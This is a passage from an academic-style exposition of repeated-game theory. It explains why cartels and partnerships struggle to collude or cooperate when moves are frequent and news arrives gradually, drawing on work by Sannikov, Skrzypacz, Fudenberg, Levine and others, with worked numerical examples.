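If fines are unlimited, the firms can set the price cutoff so low that they almost never pay, and raise the fine enough to still deter cheating. If the cutoff is z standard deviations below the expected price, the expected cost of the fines is roughly proportional to 1/z, so the firms can make it as small as they like by lowering the cutoff. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that firms can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit this way at any period length.

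The fines would have to be extremely large, though. Suppose the firms in the running example set output daily and each produces 1/4. By a rough calculation, collusion beats the one-shot equilibrium only if the cutoff is more than ten standard deviations below the expected price. The fine would then have to exceed what a firm earns from collusion in 10²⁰ years. Any fixed limit on the fine per period again makes collusion impossible as Δ shrinks. The same happens if firms start with finite wealth and can't pay more than they have.

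### Capacity limits

Taking turns fails because the monopolist can lower the price by producing more. But if neither firm can produce more than 1/2, the monopolist is already at full capacity and can't do this. The firms can then reward it after low prices without tempting it to cheat.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz construct a scheme that achieves full collusion in this case. Firm A produces 1/2 in odd periods and firm B produces 1/2 in even periods, while the other firm produces nothing. At the end of each period, the active firm pays the idle firm the revenue from selling 1/2 at that period's market price.

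If A is active and produces 1/2, it hands over everything it earned and ends the period with zero. If it produces less, it earns less but still owes the same multiple of the price, and the price is now higher. It therefore loses money on average by producing less, and it can't produce more.

B, the idle firm, receives the revenue from A's output and would also keep the revenue from anything it sold. Its income therefore equals the revenue of the whole market, which is highest when total output is 1/2. Since A already produces that amount, B does best by producing nothing. The firms swap roles in the next period, so each earns the collusive profit of 1/8 on average.

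If periods are short, the firms don't need a court to enforce the payments. They can cap the payments by treating any price more than ten standard deviations from its average as if it were ten standard deviations away, and by slightly adjusting the other payments. In the running example with daily moves, the largest payment would be about 0.009. If a firm refused to pay and its rival responded by returning to Cournot output forever, the firm would lose future collusive gains worth about 0.14, so it is better off paying.

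The firms need cash to deter cheating with transfers, and can't replace it with promises of longer turns in the future. The gain from cheating for one period is proportional to the period's length, Δ, and the evidence of cheating is proportional to √Δ, so the transfer that deters it must be proportional to √Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that, as Δ shrinks, the largest difference in future profit the firms can create between themselves shrinks faster than √Δ. They also show that capacity limits don't help if the firms always behave alike.

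### When rising costs make a difference

A capacity limit is an extreme case of rising production costs. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also consider the case where each extra unit costs more as a firm produces more. Collusion through symmetric schemes still becomes impossible as Δ shrinks (Proposition 3).

For asymmetric schemes, it depends on how marginal cost rises. Let c′(a) and c′(b) be the cost of an extra unit for each firm. In the running example, the combined temptation per extra unit becomes

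2 − 3Q − c′(a) − c′(b).

Dividing total output unequally helps the cartel only if it reduces the firms' combined temptation to cheat. If marginal cost rises along a straight line, the division makes no difference, because one firm's marginal cost rises by as much as the other's falls. If marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate, an unequal division increases the temptation. Proposition 4 states that collusion is impossible in the limit, even with transfers, when marginal cost is weakly concave, meaning that it never rises at an increasing rate. This condition covers both cases, as well as constant marginal cost.

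If marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, an unequal division can reduce the combined temptation. The busier firm may face such a high cost of expanding that it no longer wants to, and the cartel can then use transfers to discipline the other firm. This limits the theorem, because production costs often rise steeply as a plant approaches capacity. But collusion may still fail in these cases, because Proposition 4 gives only a sufficient condition for impossibility.

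### Products that are different enough

If A and B sell different products, each product can have its own price. A's output then affects A's price more than it affects B's price, so the firms can compare the two prices to judge who has overproduced.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz represent this with two noisy signals. The first gives a weight of α to A's output and 1 − α to B's, and the second does the reverse. When α is 1, each signal reflects only one firm's output. When α is 1/2, both signals reflect only the total, and the firms again can't tell which of them cheated.

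An extra unit from A changes the difference between the signals by 2α − 1. At α = 0.55, this change is one-tenth as large as at α = 1, but the noise is the same. A payment based on the difference must therefore respond ten times as strongly to deter the same cheating. When the firms pay each other in future profit instead of cash, such strong responses cause large swings in how they divide the market. These swings are costly because the firms earn less in total when their positions become very unequal.

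Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore expect that making products slightly different won't help the cartel much. They conjecture that, for a given interest rate, the best profit at small Δ approaches the one-shot profit as α approaches 1/2. If they are right, a cartel might want to make its members' products more distinct to monitor them better.

### When firms can see each other's sales

Information about each individual firm can also make attribution possible. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, study a market in which firms set prices secretly but can see each other's sales. A fixed number of customers each buy one unit, and chance affects which firm they choose.

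Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that symmetric punishments, such as a price war that starts whenever one firm sells suspiciously much, can't support any collusion in this market, no matter how patient the firms are. A small price cut makes the firm that cuts its price more likely to sell too much, but it makes its rival less likely to do so. These effects cancel, so the cut doesn't make a price war more likely.

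Suppose firms A and B compete for two customers, and a price war starts if either firm wins both. When their prices are equal, each customer is equally likely to choose either firm, so the chance of a price war is 50 percent. If A cuts its price slightly and attracts each customer with a probability of 55 percent, the chance that A wins both is 30.25 percent and the chance that B does is 20.25 percent. The total is 50.5 percent, so A's price cut barely changes the risk of a price war.

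Transfers solve this problem because they treat the two firms differently. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, each firm pays a fee z for every unit it sells, which the other cartel members share. With two firms, when A takes a sale from B, A pays z and also loses the z it would have received from B. Each firm therefore sets its price as if every unit cost it an extra 2z, although the money stays in the cartel. The firms can raise their prices as far as they want by setting a high enough fee.

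The firms must be patient enough to pay what they owe. If a firm refuses, the cartel returns to competitive prices forever, so the firm compares its payment with the value of future collusion. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that customers buy the same total amount at any price, so they caution against taking the very high prices literally. Their result on symmetric punishments is less sensitive to this assumption. If total demand responds only slightly to prices, price wars can support prices only slightly above the competitive level.

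The scheme also requires reliable sales figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz report that the citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' reports. That cartel used sales between members as transfers, and the lysine cartel also collected figures on each member's sales. These cases fit the model's emphasis on attribution, but Harrington and Skrzypacz keep the period length fixed, so the model doesn't show how the scheme would perform when firms move very frequently.

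### Random output and private strategies

Propositions 1 and 2 apply to firms that don't randomize their output. Sannikov and Skrzypacz discuss two kinds of strategy that don't meet this restriction, but without complete proofs.

First, firms could randomize while still basing their strategies only on past prices. This doesn't help them tell who cheated if both can always produce more, because adding one unit to every output A might choose has the same effect on prices as adding one unit to every output B might choose. But if each firm sometimes produces at full capacity, it can't add a unit at those times, so the firms may be able to tell who cheated and support collusion with balanced transfers. The basic model includes a large capacity limit, so this is a possible exception to the impossibility result even in the market that Sannikov and Skrzypacz study.

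Second, a firm could use a private strategy, which also depends on its own past output. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, showed that players can sometimes use information better this way and achieve more efficient outcomes. In a duopoly, a firm could occasionally change its output secretly to test its rival. If the price is more sensitive to total output at the new level, it gives better evidence of whether the rival has cheated.

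Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that this advantage is too small when firms move very often. As long as the slope of the demand curve is bounded, a test can increase the effect of cheating on the price only by a limited factor. The false-alarm probability per period is still about √Δ, so price wars remain too frequent. In the running example, demand is linear, so testing brings no improvement.

This argument covers the main known use of private strategies, but there could be others. Sannikov and Skrzypacz conjecture, but do not prove, that all equilibrium profits, including those from private strategies, converge to the one-shot profit as Δ shrinks.

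Rahman's later work doesn't settle this conjecture, because it allows the players to communicate, but it does show that communication can restore attribution. Besides the hidden scores described earlier, he proposes secret monitoring, which he illustrates with two partners who can each work or shirk. A mediator usually tells both to work but occasionally tells one secretly to shirk. The mediator reveals its instructions after the partners have acted and seen a noisy signal of their joint effort.

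Suppose the mediator told A to work and B to shirk. If the signal is bad, A pays B, and if it is good, B pays A. A doesn't want to shirk, because that would make a bad signal more likely, and A would then have to pay if B had been told to shirk. B can't make the signal any worse to collect the payment, because it was told to shirk anyway. The secret instructions put B in the same position as the monopolist at full capacity, so the partners can use balanced transfers.

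Rahman shows that secret monitoring also works in a duopoly with frequent moves if the market satisfies a condition that lets the firms identify who obeyed. He finds that firms can do without the mediator by telling each other, after a delay, their intended outputs.

Communication can also help when firms have even less information. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, consider firms that see neither their rivals' prices nor sales, as in Stigler's model of secret price cuts. For a fixed discount factor, they identify conditions under which firms can collude almost perfectly if they exchange costless, unverifiable messages. Under the same conditions, every equilibrium without such messages falls short of that outcome by at least a fixed margin.

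## Gradual news and sudden events

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's duopolists learn about each other from a price that moves constantly and reveals little on any one day. In other partnerships, the partners learn from occasional events, such as a machine breakdown, a customer complaint or the loss of a large client, and nothing informative happens in between. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom studied such partnerships in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), sixteen years before the duopoly theorem.

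"Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships" separates the effect of a lower interest rate from that of a shorter period Δ. If partners can see each other's actions, the two changes are equivalent, because both push the discount factor towards 1. If partners see only imperfect signals, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but a shorter period, like a shorter reporting lag, makes it harder when the interest rate is low. How much harder depends on whether the events partners observe are bad news, which arrives more often when someone cheats, or good news, which arrives more often when everyone cooperates.

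In the model, events follow a Poisson process. If events arrive at a rate of λ per year, the chance of one in a short period of Δ years is about λΔ, whatever happened before. The chance of two is about (λΔ)²/2, which is far smaller.

### A partnership that learns from losses

Sannikov and Skrzypacz use a partnership with simple numbers to compare the different kinds of news. Two partners, A and B, can each work or shirk. Working costs a partner 5 a year. Each partner receives 7 a year if both work, 4 if only one does and nothing if neither does. After subtracting the cost of effort, their yearly payoffs (A's first) are:

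| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A shirks | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Shirking pays more whatever the other partner does, so in the one-shot equilibrium both shirk and earn zero.

Suppose the business has a long-term contract that pays a steady 14.5 a year, but production mistakes sometimes cause a loss of 2. When both partners work, losses arrive at a rate of 0.25 a year, or one every four years. When one shirks, the rate is 3.25. Both partners see the losses, but not each other's effort.

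A partner who shirks while the other works gains 2 a year and causes three extra losses a year. If every loss costs each partner 2/3 in future payoffs, shirking brings no net gain. But even when both work, bad luck causes an average of 0.25 losses a year, so the penalty costs each partner 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/6 a year, and each earns about 1.83 instead of 2.

In general, let g be the yearly gain from shirking, λ the rate of losses when both partners work and λ′ the rate when one shirks. Then

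penalty per loss = g/(λ′ − λ)

yearly cost of false alarms = g × λ/(λ′ − λ).

The period length Δ appears in neither formula because halving the period halves the gain from shirking for one period, the extra chance of a loss and the chance of an unlucky loss. A loss is 13 times as likely when one partner shirks, whether the partners adjust their effort monthly or hourly. Shorter periods make a loss less likely in any given period, but they don't weaken the evidence that a loss provides.

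The partners can impose the penalty by sometimes ending their cooperation after a loss. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a payoff of 1.83 a year forever is worth about 18.3 today. A penalty of 2/3 is 3.6 percent of that, so after each loss the partners could draw a random number in public and stop working for good with a probability of 3.6 percent. If both always work until then, their cooperation lasts about 110 years on average, however short the periods are, whereas false alarms in the duopoly become more frequent as periods shrink.

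Frequent moves still lower the partners' payoffs. If they could change their effort only once a year, they could ignore the first two losses in a year and punish only after the third. Three losses in a year are almost 300 times as likely when one partner shirks as when both work, and by a similar calculation, false alarms would reduce each partner's payoff by less than 0.01 a year. With daily moves, they can't wait for several losses on the same day. Two losses in a day are even stronger evidence than one, but they are so rare that even the threat of losing all future payoffs would not deter a day of shirking. They also can't add up the losses over a year, because a partner who reached December without any would have little reason to keep working.

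Cooperation also requires losses to be informative enough. With the payoffs above, false alarms reduce payoffs by less than 2 only if shirking more than doubles the rate of losses. If losses never happened while both partners worked, λ would be zero and the penalty would not reduce their payoffs. *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, a study of partnerships with frequent actions, likewise notes in its 2021 literature review that efficient symmetric equilibria exist when perfectly revealing bad news is available.

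### When the only news is good

Now suppose the partners prepare proposals for a few large clients. They have different expertise and can't judge each other's contribution, so they learn only from the clients' decisions. Each sale brings in 2, and the business has fixed costs of 2 a year. Sales arrive at a rate of 8 a year if both partners work and 5 if one shirks. The expected payoffs are the same as before, and shirking again changes the rate by three events a year.

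A sale is evidence that both partners worked, so punishing them after a sale would encourage shirking. The partners have to punish the absence of sales instead. But if they adjust their effort daily, the chance of a day without a sale is 97.8 percent even when both work, and 98.6 percent when one shirks.

To deter shirking, the penalty for each such day would have to be about 0.68 per partner. This is almost the same as the penalty for a loss in the previous example, but it would now apply on about 357 days a year. Each partner would bear penalties of more than 240 a year to protect a payoff of 2.

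A period of Δ years without a sale is e^(3Δ) times as likely when one partner shirks as when neither does, and no other outcome is stronger evidence of shirking. False alarms therefore cost each partner at least 2/(e^(3Δ) − 1) a year, which is less than 2 only if Δ is longer than about twelve weeks. With shorter periods, partners who always behave alike can't do better than shirking, no matter how low the interest rate is.

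Sannikov and Skrzypacz contrast this with the duopoly, where patience does help if the period length is fixed. A low enough price can provide almost arbitrarily strong evidence, whereas a short stretch without sales can provide only limited evidence.

Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, found the same pattern when only one party stays in the relationship. For example, a seller might deal with a new customer every period and be tempted to cheat each one. Customers know the seller's conduct only through past signals. If cheating makes bad events more frequent, the seller can sustain some trust even as periods shrink, and the formula for the value lost to false alarms is the same as in the partnership. If the only events are good news, or if the news is gradual and cheating doesn't change how noisy it is, trust collapses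 and the outcome is the same as in a one-shot game.

As periods become very short, a test for cheating can sustain collusion only if it meets two requirements. First, cheating must raise the chance of punishment by enough relative to the chance of a false alarm. Second, that increase must shrink no faster than the period length, or the threat of punishment becomes weaker than the temptation to cheat. Tests based on rare bad events can meet both requirements. When news arrives gradually, a strict cutoff, which punishes only after extremely bad news, meets the first requirement but fails the second, while a cutoff loose enough to deter cheating produces too many false alarms.

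### What each kind of news can support

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, value burning is the only way to punish the seller, because a customer who leaves the market can't receive future payoffs. Two players who stay in the game can also transfer future payoffs from one to the other. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved a theorem that covers both methods in repeated games where two players each choose from a finite list of actions.

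The players may receive gradual and sudden news at the same time. Members of a team can watch a project move towards completion and also learn from breakdowns. A chemicals cartel can follow futures prices and occasionally see a large client make a purchase. These two kinds of news are enough to describe any information that is independent and identically distributed across periods when actions stay fixed. A mathematical result called the Lévy decomposition shows that such information splits into a continuous Brownian part and a Poisson part made of jumps.

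According to the theorem, as periods become short, players can use gradual news to provide incentives only through transfers, while they can use sudden events to do so through transfers or value burning. The payoff pairs that players A and B can sustain form a set on a graph with one player's payoff on each axis. A transfer moves the players along the outer edge of this set, and value burning moves them inward.

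Sannikov and Skrzypacz derive an upper bound on this set by allowing the players to use information only in restricted ways. Four restrictions define the bound:

- **Gradual news triggers only transfers.** Burning value after bad gradual news would cause too many false alarms, as it does in the duopoly.
- **Players respond to jumps and gradual news separately.** A jump reveals so much more than the gradual news from the same short period that combining them barely improves the test.
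- **Players ignore multiple jumps in one period.** These have a probability proportional to Δ², which is too small to deter a gain proportional to Δ.
- **Transfers are proportional to the gradual signal.** A signal twice as far from its expected value leads to a transfer twice as large, with no special reward or penalty for extreme signals.

The last restriction follows from the shape of the set of sustainable payoffs. If the set's edge is curved, a transfer along a straight line would take the players outside it, so they must give up a little joint payoff to stay inside. This loss grows with the square of the transfer, so a transfer of 2 loses four times as much as a transfer of 1. The players therefore do better to spread transfers over all signals, in proportion to the evidence each provides, than to make large transfers after a few extreme signals.

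Transfers can still work when firms move frequently because the loss from curvature is proportional to the square of the transfer. If each period lasts Δ years, a typical transfer is proportional to √Δ, so the loss per period is proportional to Δ. There are 1/Δ periods in a year, so the yearly loss stays bounded, and it becomes small when firms are patient. Price wars fail because false alarms destroy an amount of value closer to √Δ in every period, and the yearly total grows without limit as periods get shorter.

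At any interest rate, once periods are short enough, every equilibrium in which players don't randomize gives them payoffs inside the bound or very close to it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also prove that, except in special borderline games, sufficiently patient players who move frequently can reach any payoffs inside the bound. Impatient players may fall well short of it, because they have less future payoff to transfer or destroy.

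The theorem concerns news about hidden actions. In other settings, gradual news isn't always worse than sudden events. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) considers players who learn whether a risky project is worth pursuing, where each is tempted to play safe and let the others experiment. Players who act frequently can achieve efficiency whenever gradual news about the project is informative. If they learn only from sudden events, they may be unable to achieve it, because the loss from stopping for one period shrinks at the same rate as the gain as periods get shorter.

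### The partnership with gradual news

Suppose A and B instead serve many small customers, so they see a continuous stream of sales. Each unit sold gives each partner a payoff of 1. Expected sales net of fixed costs are 7 units a year if both work and 4 if one shirks, which gives the same payoffs as before. The noise in yearly sales has a standard deviation of 1, so a year of shirking by one partner lowers sales by three standard deviations. The partners therefore have a very good idea of how the business is doing over a year, but if they can change their effort often enough, they can't use this information to punish both of them without losing too much of their payoffs.

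Transfers are the remaining option. Let βA be the extra reward A receives for each unit of sales, on top of its normal share, and let βB be the corresponding reward for B. These rewards consist of future payoffs, such as a longer turn in a favorable role.

If B works, A's effort raises sales by three units. A receives 3 from its normal share, but its effort costs 5, so it needs a reward of at least 2/3 per unit. B needs the same if A works. But with pure transfers, one partner must pay whatever the other receives, so the rewards sum to zero (βA + βB = 0). The rewards therefore can't both be positive, and the partners can't sustain an outcome in which both work.

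They can still have one partner work at a time. If B shirks, A's effort raises sales by four units, so A receives 4 and pays 5. A now needs only an extra 1/4 per unit to make up the difference. B can provide this by giving A 1/4 in future payoffs for each unit sold above the expected amount and taking 1/4 from A for each unit below it.

B would like sales to be low because its payment to A rises with them, but it is already shirking and can't reduce them further. Working would cost B more than its share of the extra revenue and would also increase that payment. So B keeps shirking and A keeps working.

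When A works alone, it earns −1 and B earns 4. If the partners are patient, they can swap roles over time and each earn close to 1.5 a year. Their joint payoff is then close to 3, compared with 4 if both worked and zero in the one-shot equilibrium.

Taking turns also helps partners who see only good news. After each sale, the shirking partner can transfer 1/4 in future payoffs to the working one. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that good news can therefore support cooperation in asymmetric schemes, but not in symmetric ones. With losses, both partners can work and earn about 1.83 each. The table gives the best payoffs that patient partners can approach when they move very frequently.

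| What the partners see | Best payoff each if they always behave alike | Best joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rare losses (bad news) | about 1.83 | about 3.67 |
| Rare sales (good news) | 0 | 3 |
| A continuous stream of sales | 0 | 3 |

### Why the duopoly keeps nothing

If both partners are supposed to work, sales fall by the same amount whichever of them shirks, so, like the duopolists, they cannot tell from sales who is responsible. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that this alone does not make cooperation impossible, because the actions available to the players also matter.

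When only A is supposed to work, any shirking that reduces sales must be A's, because B is already making as little effort as it can. Taking turns fails in the duopoly because the active monopolist can still overproduce to collect a reward for low prices. B can't lower sales any further to collect a reward, so it is like a monopolist already producing at full capacity.

The partners also have only two choices, so transfers can affect one of them without changing what the other does. There can be less scope for this when players have more choices, as another example in Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), *Supplement to "The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions"*, shows. Each partner can choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2. An effort of *a* costs *a*² and gives each partner 2*a*. In the one-shot equilibrium both choose 1 and earn 3, although both would earn 4 if they chose 2.

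Suppose partners A and B see a gradual signal of their total effort and use transfers. A needs a reward of at least 1 per unit to raise its effort from 1 to 2. B must then pay 1 per unit, which makes B indifferent between an effort of 1 and an effort of 0. If both partners choose the higher effort when indifferent, A chooses 2, B chooses 1 and their joint payoff rises from 6 to 7. But if the scheme must make each partner strictly prefer the agreed effort, even slightly, the joint payoff falls back to 6.

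If effort could take any value from zero upward, even this would disappear. A partner with a reward of β per unit would choose an effort of 1 + β/2, and the other, with a reward of −β, would choose 1 − β/2. Total effort would be 2 whatever the transfer, as in the one-shot equilibrium, and dividing it unequally would only raise its cost. A transfer large enough to push one partner's effort to zero wouldn't help either, since the joint payoff would then be at most 4.

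The same thing happens in the duopoly, where firms can adjust output by arbitrarily small amounts. A transfer that makes A produce a little less makes B produce a little more, so only price wars can hold down total output. When news arrives gradually, price wars fail to do this once firms move often enough.

### Many small events amount to gradual news

Sudden events help firms collude only if each event reveals enough on its own. Every market price ultimately comes from separate transactions, but even firms with computers fast enough to react to each sale can't avoid the problem with gradual news unless each sale is that informative.

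Return to the partnership that learns from losses, and suppose some losses have nothing to do with effort. Shirking by one partner still causes three extra losses a year, so the penalty per loss is still 2/3. The partners now have to bear it for the unrelated losses as well:

| Losses a year if both work | Losses a year if one shirks | Yearly cost of false alarms to each partner | What remains of the payoff of 2 |
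|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 33 | 20 | nothing |

With 30 losses a year, the partners can still make their periods so short that two losses almost never fall in the same one. Shortening the periods doesn't help, because shirking makes each loss only 10 percent more likely. Sannikov and Skrzypacz use this reasoning to argue that frequent jumps that each reveal little affect incentives in much the same way as Brownian noise, though they offer this as an intuition, not a proved theorem.

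Fudenberg and Levine give a practical reason to model such markets with gradual news. Players often can't observe every transaction, so they see totals over periods that are short for them but long compared with the time between trades. Even if they could see each trade, an ordinary order from a small customer would be much weaker evidence of whether a rival had cheated than the unexpected loss of a large client could be. In the basic duopoly, a cartel whose members sell identical goods can't rely on transfers, so its chances of colluding when firms act quickly depend on sudden bad news that becomes much more frequent when someone cheats.

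## How far the result depends on its assumptions about noise and patience

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem describes a cartel as the period length Δ shrinks to zero while the interest rate r and the noise σ stay fixed. No real firm reaches that limit, and real prices come from separate sales, can't fall below zero and usually depend on earlier prices. If small changes to the model brought collusion back, economists could learn little from the theorem about actual cartels.

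### The order of limits

Since δ = e^(−rΔ), the discount factor approaches 1 both when firms become more patient and when they move faster, but patience helps the duopoly collude and speed hinders it. Suppose one pair of firms sets output daily and discounts profit at 10 percent a year, while another pair sets output yearly and discounts at 0.027 percent a year. Both pairs have a discount factor of 0.9997. By the formulas for the running example, the first pair can keep almost none of the gain from collusion and the second can keep up to 89 percent.

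The pairs differ in what they learn before they act, because a daily average price is much noisier than a yearly one. If r falls while Δ stays fixed, each price remains as informative as before and the future becomes more valuable. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that profit therefore approaches the fully collusive level. If Δ falls while r stays fixed, each price becomes less informative, and collusion disappears.

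Letting the interest rate r fall is the right way to compare owners who differ in patience but use the same production technology, such as growers who can plant only once a year. Letting Δ, the time between output changes, fall describes firms that install equipment to adjust output daily instead of monthly. Such equipment has no obvious effect on the interest rate, so the second limit is the relevant one for studying how flexible production affects a cartel.

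### Why patience helps fast-moving firms so little

More patience could in principle make up for faster moves. The two formulas for the upper bound on profit show how much would be needed. Together they give

v = q(1 − 2q) − (1 − 3q) × G(c)/g(c),

where v is the value of colluding at an output of q per firm, G(c) is the probability of a false alarm and g(c) is the density of the price at the cutoff. The last term is the profit that false alarms destroy. If the cutoff lies z standard deviations below the expected price, G(c)/g(c) is roughly σ/(z√Δ).

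The interest rate r affects this loss only through z. If r falls to a tenth, future profit is worth ten times as much relative to one day's gain from cheating, so the firms can make a price war about a tenth as likely. But each war then destroys ten times as much value. These effects cancel, leaving only the benefit of a slightly stricter cutoff.

The table gives rough calculations from these formulas. Each entry is the largest share of the gain from full collusion that the firms could keep.

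| Interest rate | Output set once a year | 100 times a year | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 12% | about 0.01% |
| 1% | 87% | 17% | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 22% | about 0.5% |

To keep half of the gain with daily moves, the firms would need an interest rate below 10⁻⁶⁰ a year. The cutoff would then be more than 17 standard deviations below the expected price, too far out for a bell curve to be trusted. Halving the period would roughly double the number of zeros in the required interest rate. Near-perfect collusion returns if r falls far enough at a fixed Δ, but the rates that fast-moving firms in this market would need are too low to occur in practice.

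Less noise helps much more. The loss depends mainly on σ/√Δ, so a market with a tenth of the noise supports about as much collusion with periods a hundred times shorter. If the technology that speeds up production also gives firms better data, σ may fall along with Δ. The theorem would then overstate the loss, because it holds σ fixed.

### How much information and patience cooperation needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, treat patience and the quality of information together, without tying either to a period length. They show that in any equilibrium, for any way a player might deviate,

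deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The deviation gain is what a player earns in one period by deviating, averaged over the whole game with early periods counting more. Detectability is the average squared relative change in the signals' probabilities caused by the deviation. Payoff variance measures how much the player's one-period payoff varies over the course of the game.

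The proof starts from the incentive condition that a player obeys only if deviating lowers its expected future payoff by enough to offset the gain from deviating. That loss can be large only if the deviation affects the signals and the signals affect future payoffs. Future payoffs can vary only if payoffs in particular periods vary, and discounting limits how long the players can delay that variation. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these requirements over all periods. A scheme can create a very strong incentive at one moment by making future payoffs depend mostly on what happens then, but incentives at other moments must then be weaker.

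They illustrate the bound with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Everyone sees a separate signal of each player's action, which is correct with probability π. The players' average payoff can't exceed the larger of 1/2 and

1 − (1/5) × (1 − δ)/δ × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

If the signals are right 60 percent of the time and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 0.87. If they are right only 51 percent of the time, the players need a δ of about 0.999 for a similar limit.

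The bound helps explain why collusion fails in the duopoly. When firms move often, the detectability of one period of cheating and 1 − δ are both proportional to Δ, so the period length cancels out. For a cartel that splits the monopoly quantity, with σ = 0.03 and an interest rate of 10 percent, small increases in output set the strictest requirement. By a rough calculation, each firm's expected profit must vary over time with a standard deviation of at least about 2 percent of its collusive profit. Occasional price wars would easily produce that much variation, so the bound allows collusion at any period length, although the theorem rules it out when periods are short. The firms therefore have enough information and patience over a year to satisfy the bound. Collusion fails because they can't tell who cheated, so they can deter cheating only by reducing their joint profit.

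A second theorem supports this reading. Suppose everyone sees a separate signal of each player's action and no signal is extremely rare. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the players can then achieve almost any payoffs that improve on the one-shot equilibrium, provided detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. With frequent moves, this condition requires only that the discount rate r be low enough, however short the time Δ between moves. A more general version of the theorem requires only that the signals distinguish deviations by different players, but the duopolists' price doesn't do that either.

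Two patient players can also sustain a wide range of payoffs in continuous time, where they can act at every instant, if gradual news gives separate information about each of them. Fudenberg and Levine attribute this result to Sannikov.

### More realistic prices

Sannikov and Skrzypacz derive the bell-shaped noise in the duopoly from two weaker assumptions. If price shocks are independent over time and the average price moves continuously, the average price in each period must be normally distributed.

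The model can easily be changed to rule out negative prices. Suppose total output and a normal shock determine an index *s*, and each second's market price is an increasing function of *s* that never falls below zero, such as e^*s*. The firms can recover *s* from each price, in this case by taking the logarithm, and average it over the period. As before, they test a normally distributed average whose variance is inversely proportional to Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that, if each second's price is noisy enough, the best collusive profit again comes very close to the one-shot level as Δ becomes small.

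Dependence on past prices requires more work, because a firm's output today now affects the prices it will face tomorrow. In their version with gradually moving prices, the price drifts towards a level that depends on total output. One example is

next price = (1 − aΔ) × current price + aΔ × P(Q) + noise,

where P(Q) is the long-run average price at total output Q, *a* is the speed of adjustment and the noise has variance σ²Δ. Let *a* be 1 and σ be 0.03, with time in years, and let P(Q) be 1 − Q as before. In the long run, the price varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 0.02. It averages 0.5 if the firms split the monopoly quantity and 0.33 if they produce the Cournot amount, so anyone can see from the price level whether collusion has been working.

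A firm that raises its output from 1/4 to 3/8 for one day lowers the next day's price by only about 0.0003, while ordinary daily noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0016. The price level mostly reflects what both firms did in the past. A firm deciding whether to cheat today cares how much today's extra output will change the chance of punishment, and the price is as weak a signal of that extra output as it is in the basic model.

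The benchmark for "no collusion" also changes to a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's output depends only on the current price and neither firm can gain by departing from its rule. By Proposition 5, the best symmetric collusive profit converges to the profit of the best such equilibrium, whatever the current price.

This support for the theorem is weaker than the original proof. Sannikov and Skrzypacz only sketch the argument, which covers only symmetric schemes. It also assumes that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists and that profit functions are smooth. They leave out markets in which demand shocks themselves persist. A firm that secretly changed its output in such a market would know more than its rival about future prices, which makes the analysis much harder.

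### Noise that shrinks faster

The theorem also doesn't seem to depend on the exact rate at which noise accumulates. With Brownian noise, cheating shifts the total signal over a period of length Δ by an amount proportional to Δ, while its standard deviation is proportional to √Δ. Fudenberg and Levine replaced √Δ with Δ^α in their model of a seller who deals with a new customer every period. They found that for any α below 1, the seller can't sustain any trust in the limit as Δ goes to zero.

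Collusion still fails for α between 1/2 and 1, which is surprising because the noise then disappears so quickly that the signal follows a predictable path in the limit. The earlier argument about false alarms applies with Δ^α in place of √Δ. The probability of a false alarm shrinks only slightly faster than Δ^α, which is still too slow. At α = 1, one period of cheating shifts the signal by the same number of standard deviations however short the period is, and a patient seller can come close to the best possible outcome.

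### When cheating changes the size of the noise

The result is much more fragile if cheating affects the variance of the signal as well as its average. Over a very short period, a change in the average is tiny compared with the noise, but a change in the amount of noise remains fully visible. If cheating doubles the standard deviation of a day's signal, it also doubles that of an hour's signal.

Suppose cheating does double the standard deviation, and customers become suspicious only when a signal differs from its usual average by more than four times the usual standard deviation. This happens about once in 16,000 periods if the seller is honest, and in about 4.6 percent of periods if the seller cheats. If g is the yearly gain from cheating and the punishment is just strong enough to deter it, false alarms cost the seller about g/700 a year, even if the periods are made shorter.

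Even if cheating raises the standard deviation by only 10 percent, a threshold of five standard deviations reduces the loss from false alarms to about 12 percent of g, and stricter thresholds reduce it further. Fudenberg and Levine prove that whenever cheating increases the variance, the seller can come arbitrarily close to the best outcome at any interest rate, if periods are short enough. They therefore call the case in which actions change only the average a knife-edge.

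It matters whether cheating makes the signal more or less noisy. If it makes the signal less noisy, the suspicious results are those close to the average, and cheating can make these only moderately more likely. If cheating halves the standard deviation, they are at most twice as likely, so false alarms cost at least g a year. If it lowers the standard deviation by 10 percent, false alarms cost at least 9g a year. Firms can sustain some cooperation only if it is worth more than this cost.

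How much this weakens the duopoly theorem depends on how firms cheat. Fudenberg and Levine give their seller only two actions, and they caution that a player with more options might mix several forms of cheating to keep the variance at its normal level. A test based on variance would not detect a firm that can overproduce without making the price more erratic. In the basic duopoly, every increase in output is of this kind, because it lowers the expected price without changing the demand shocks.

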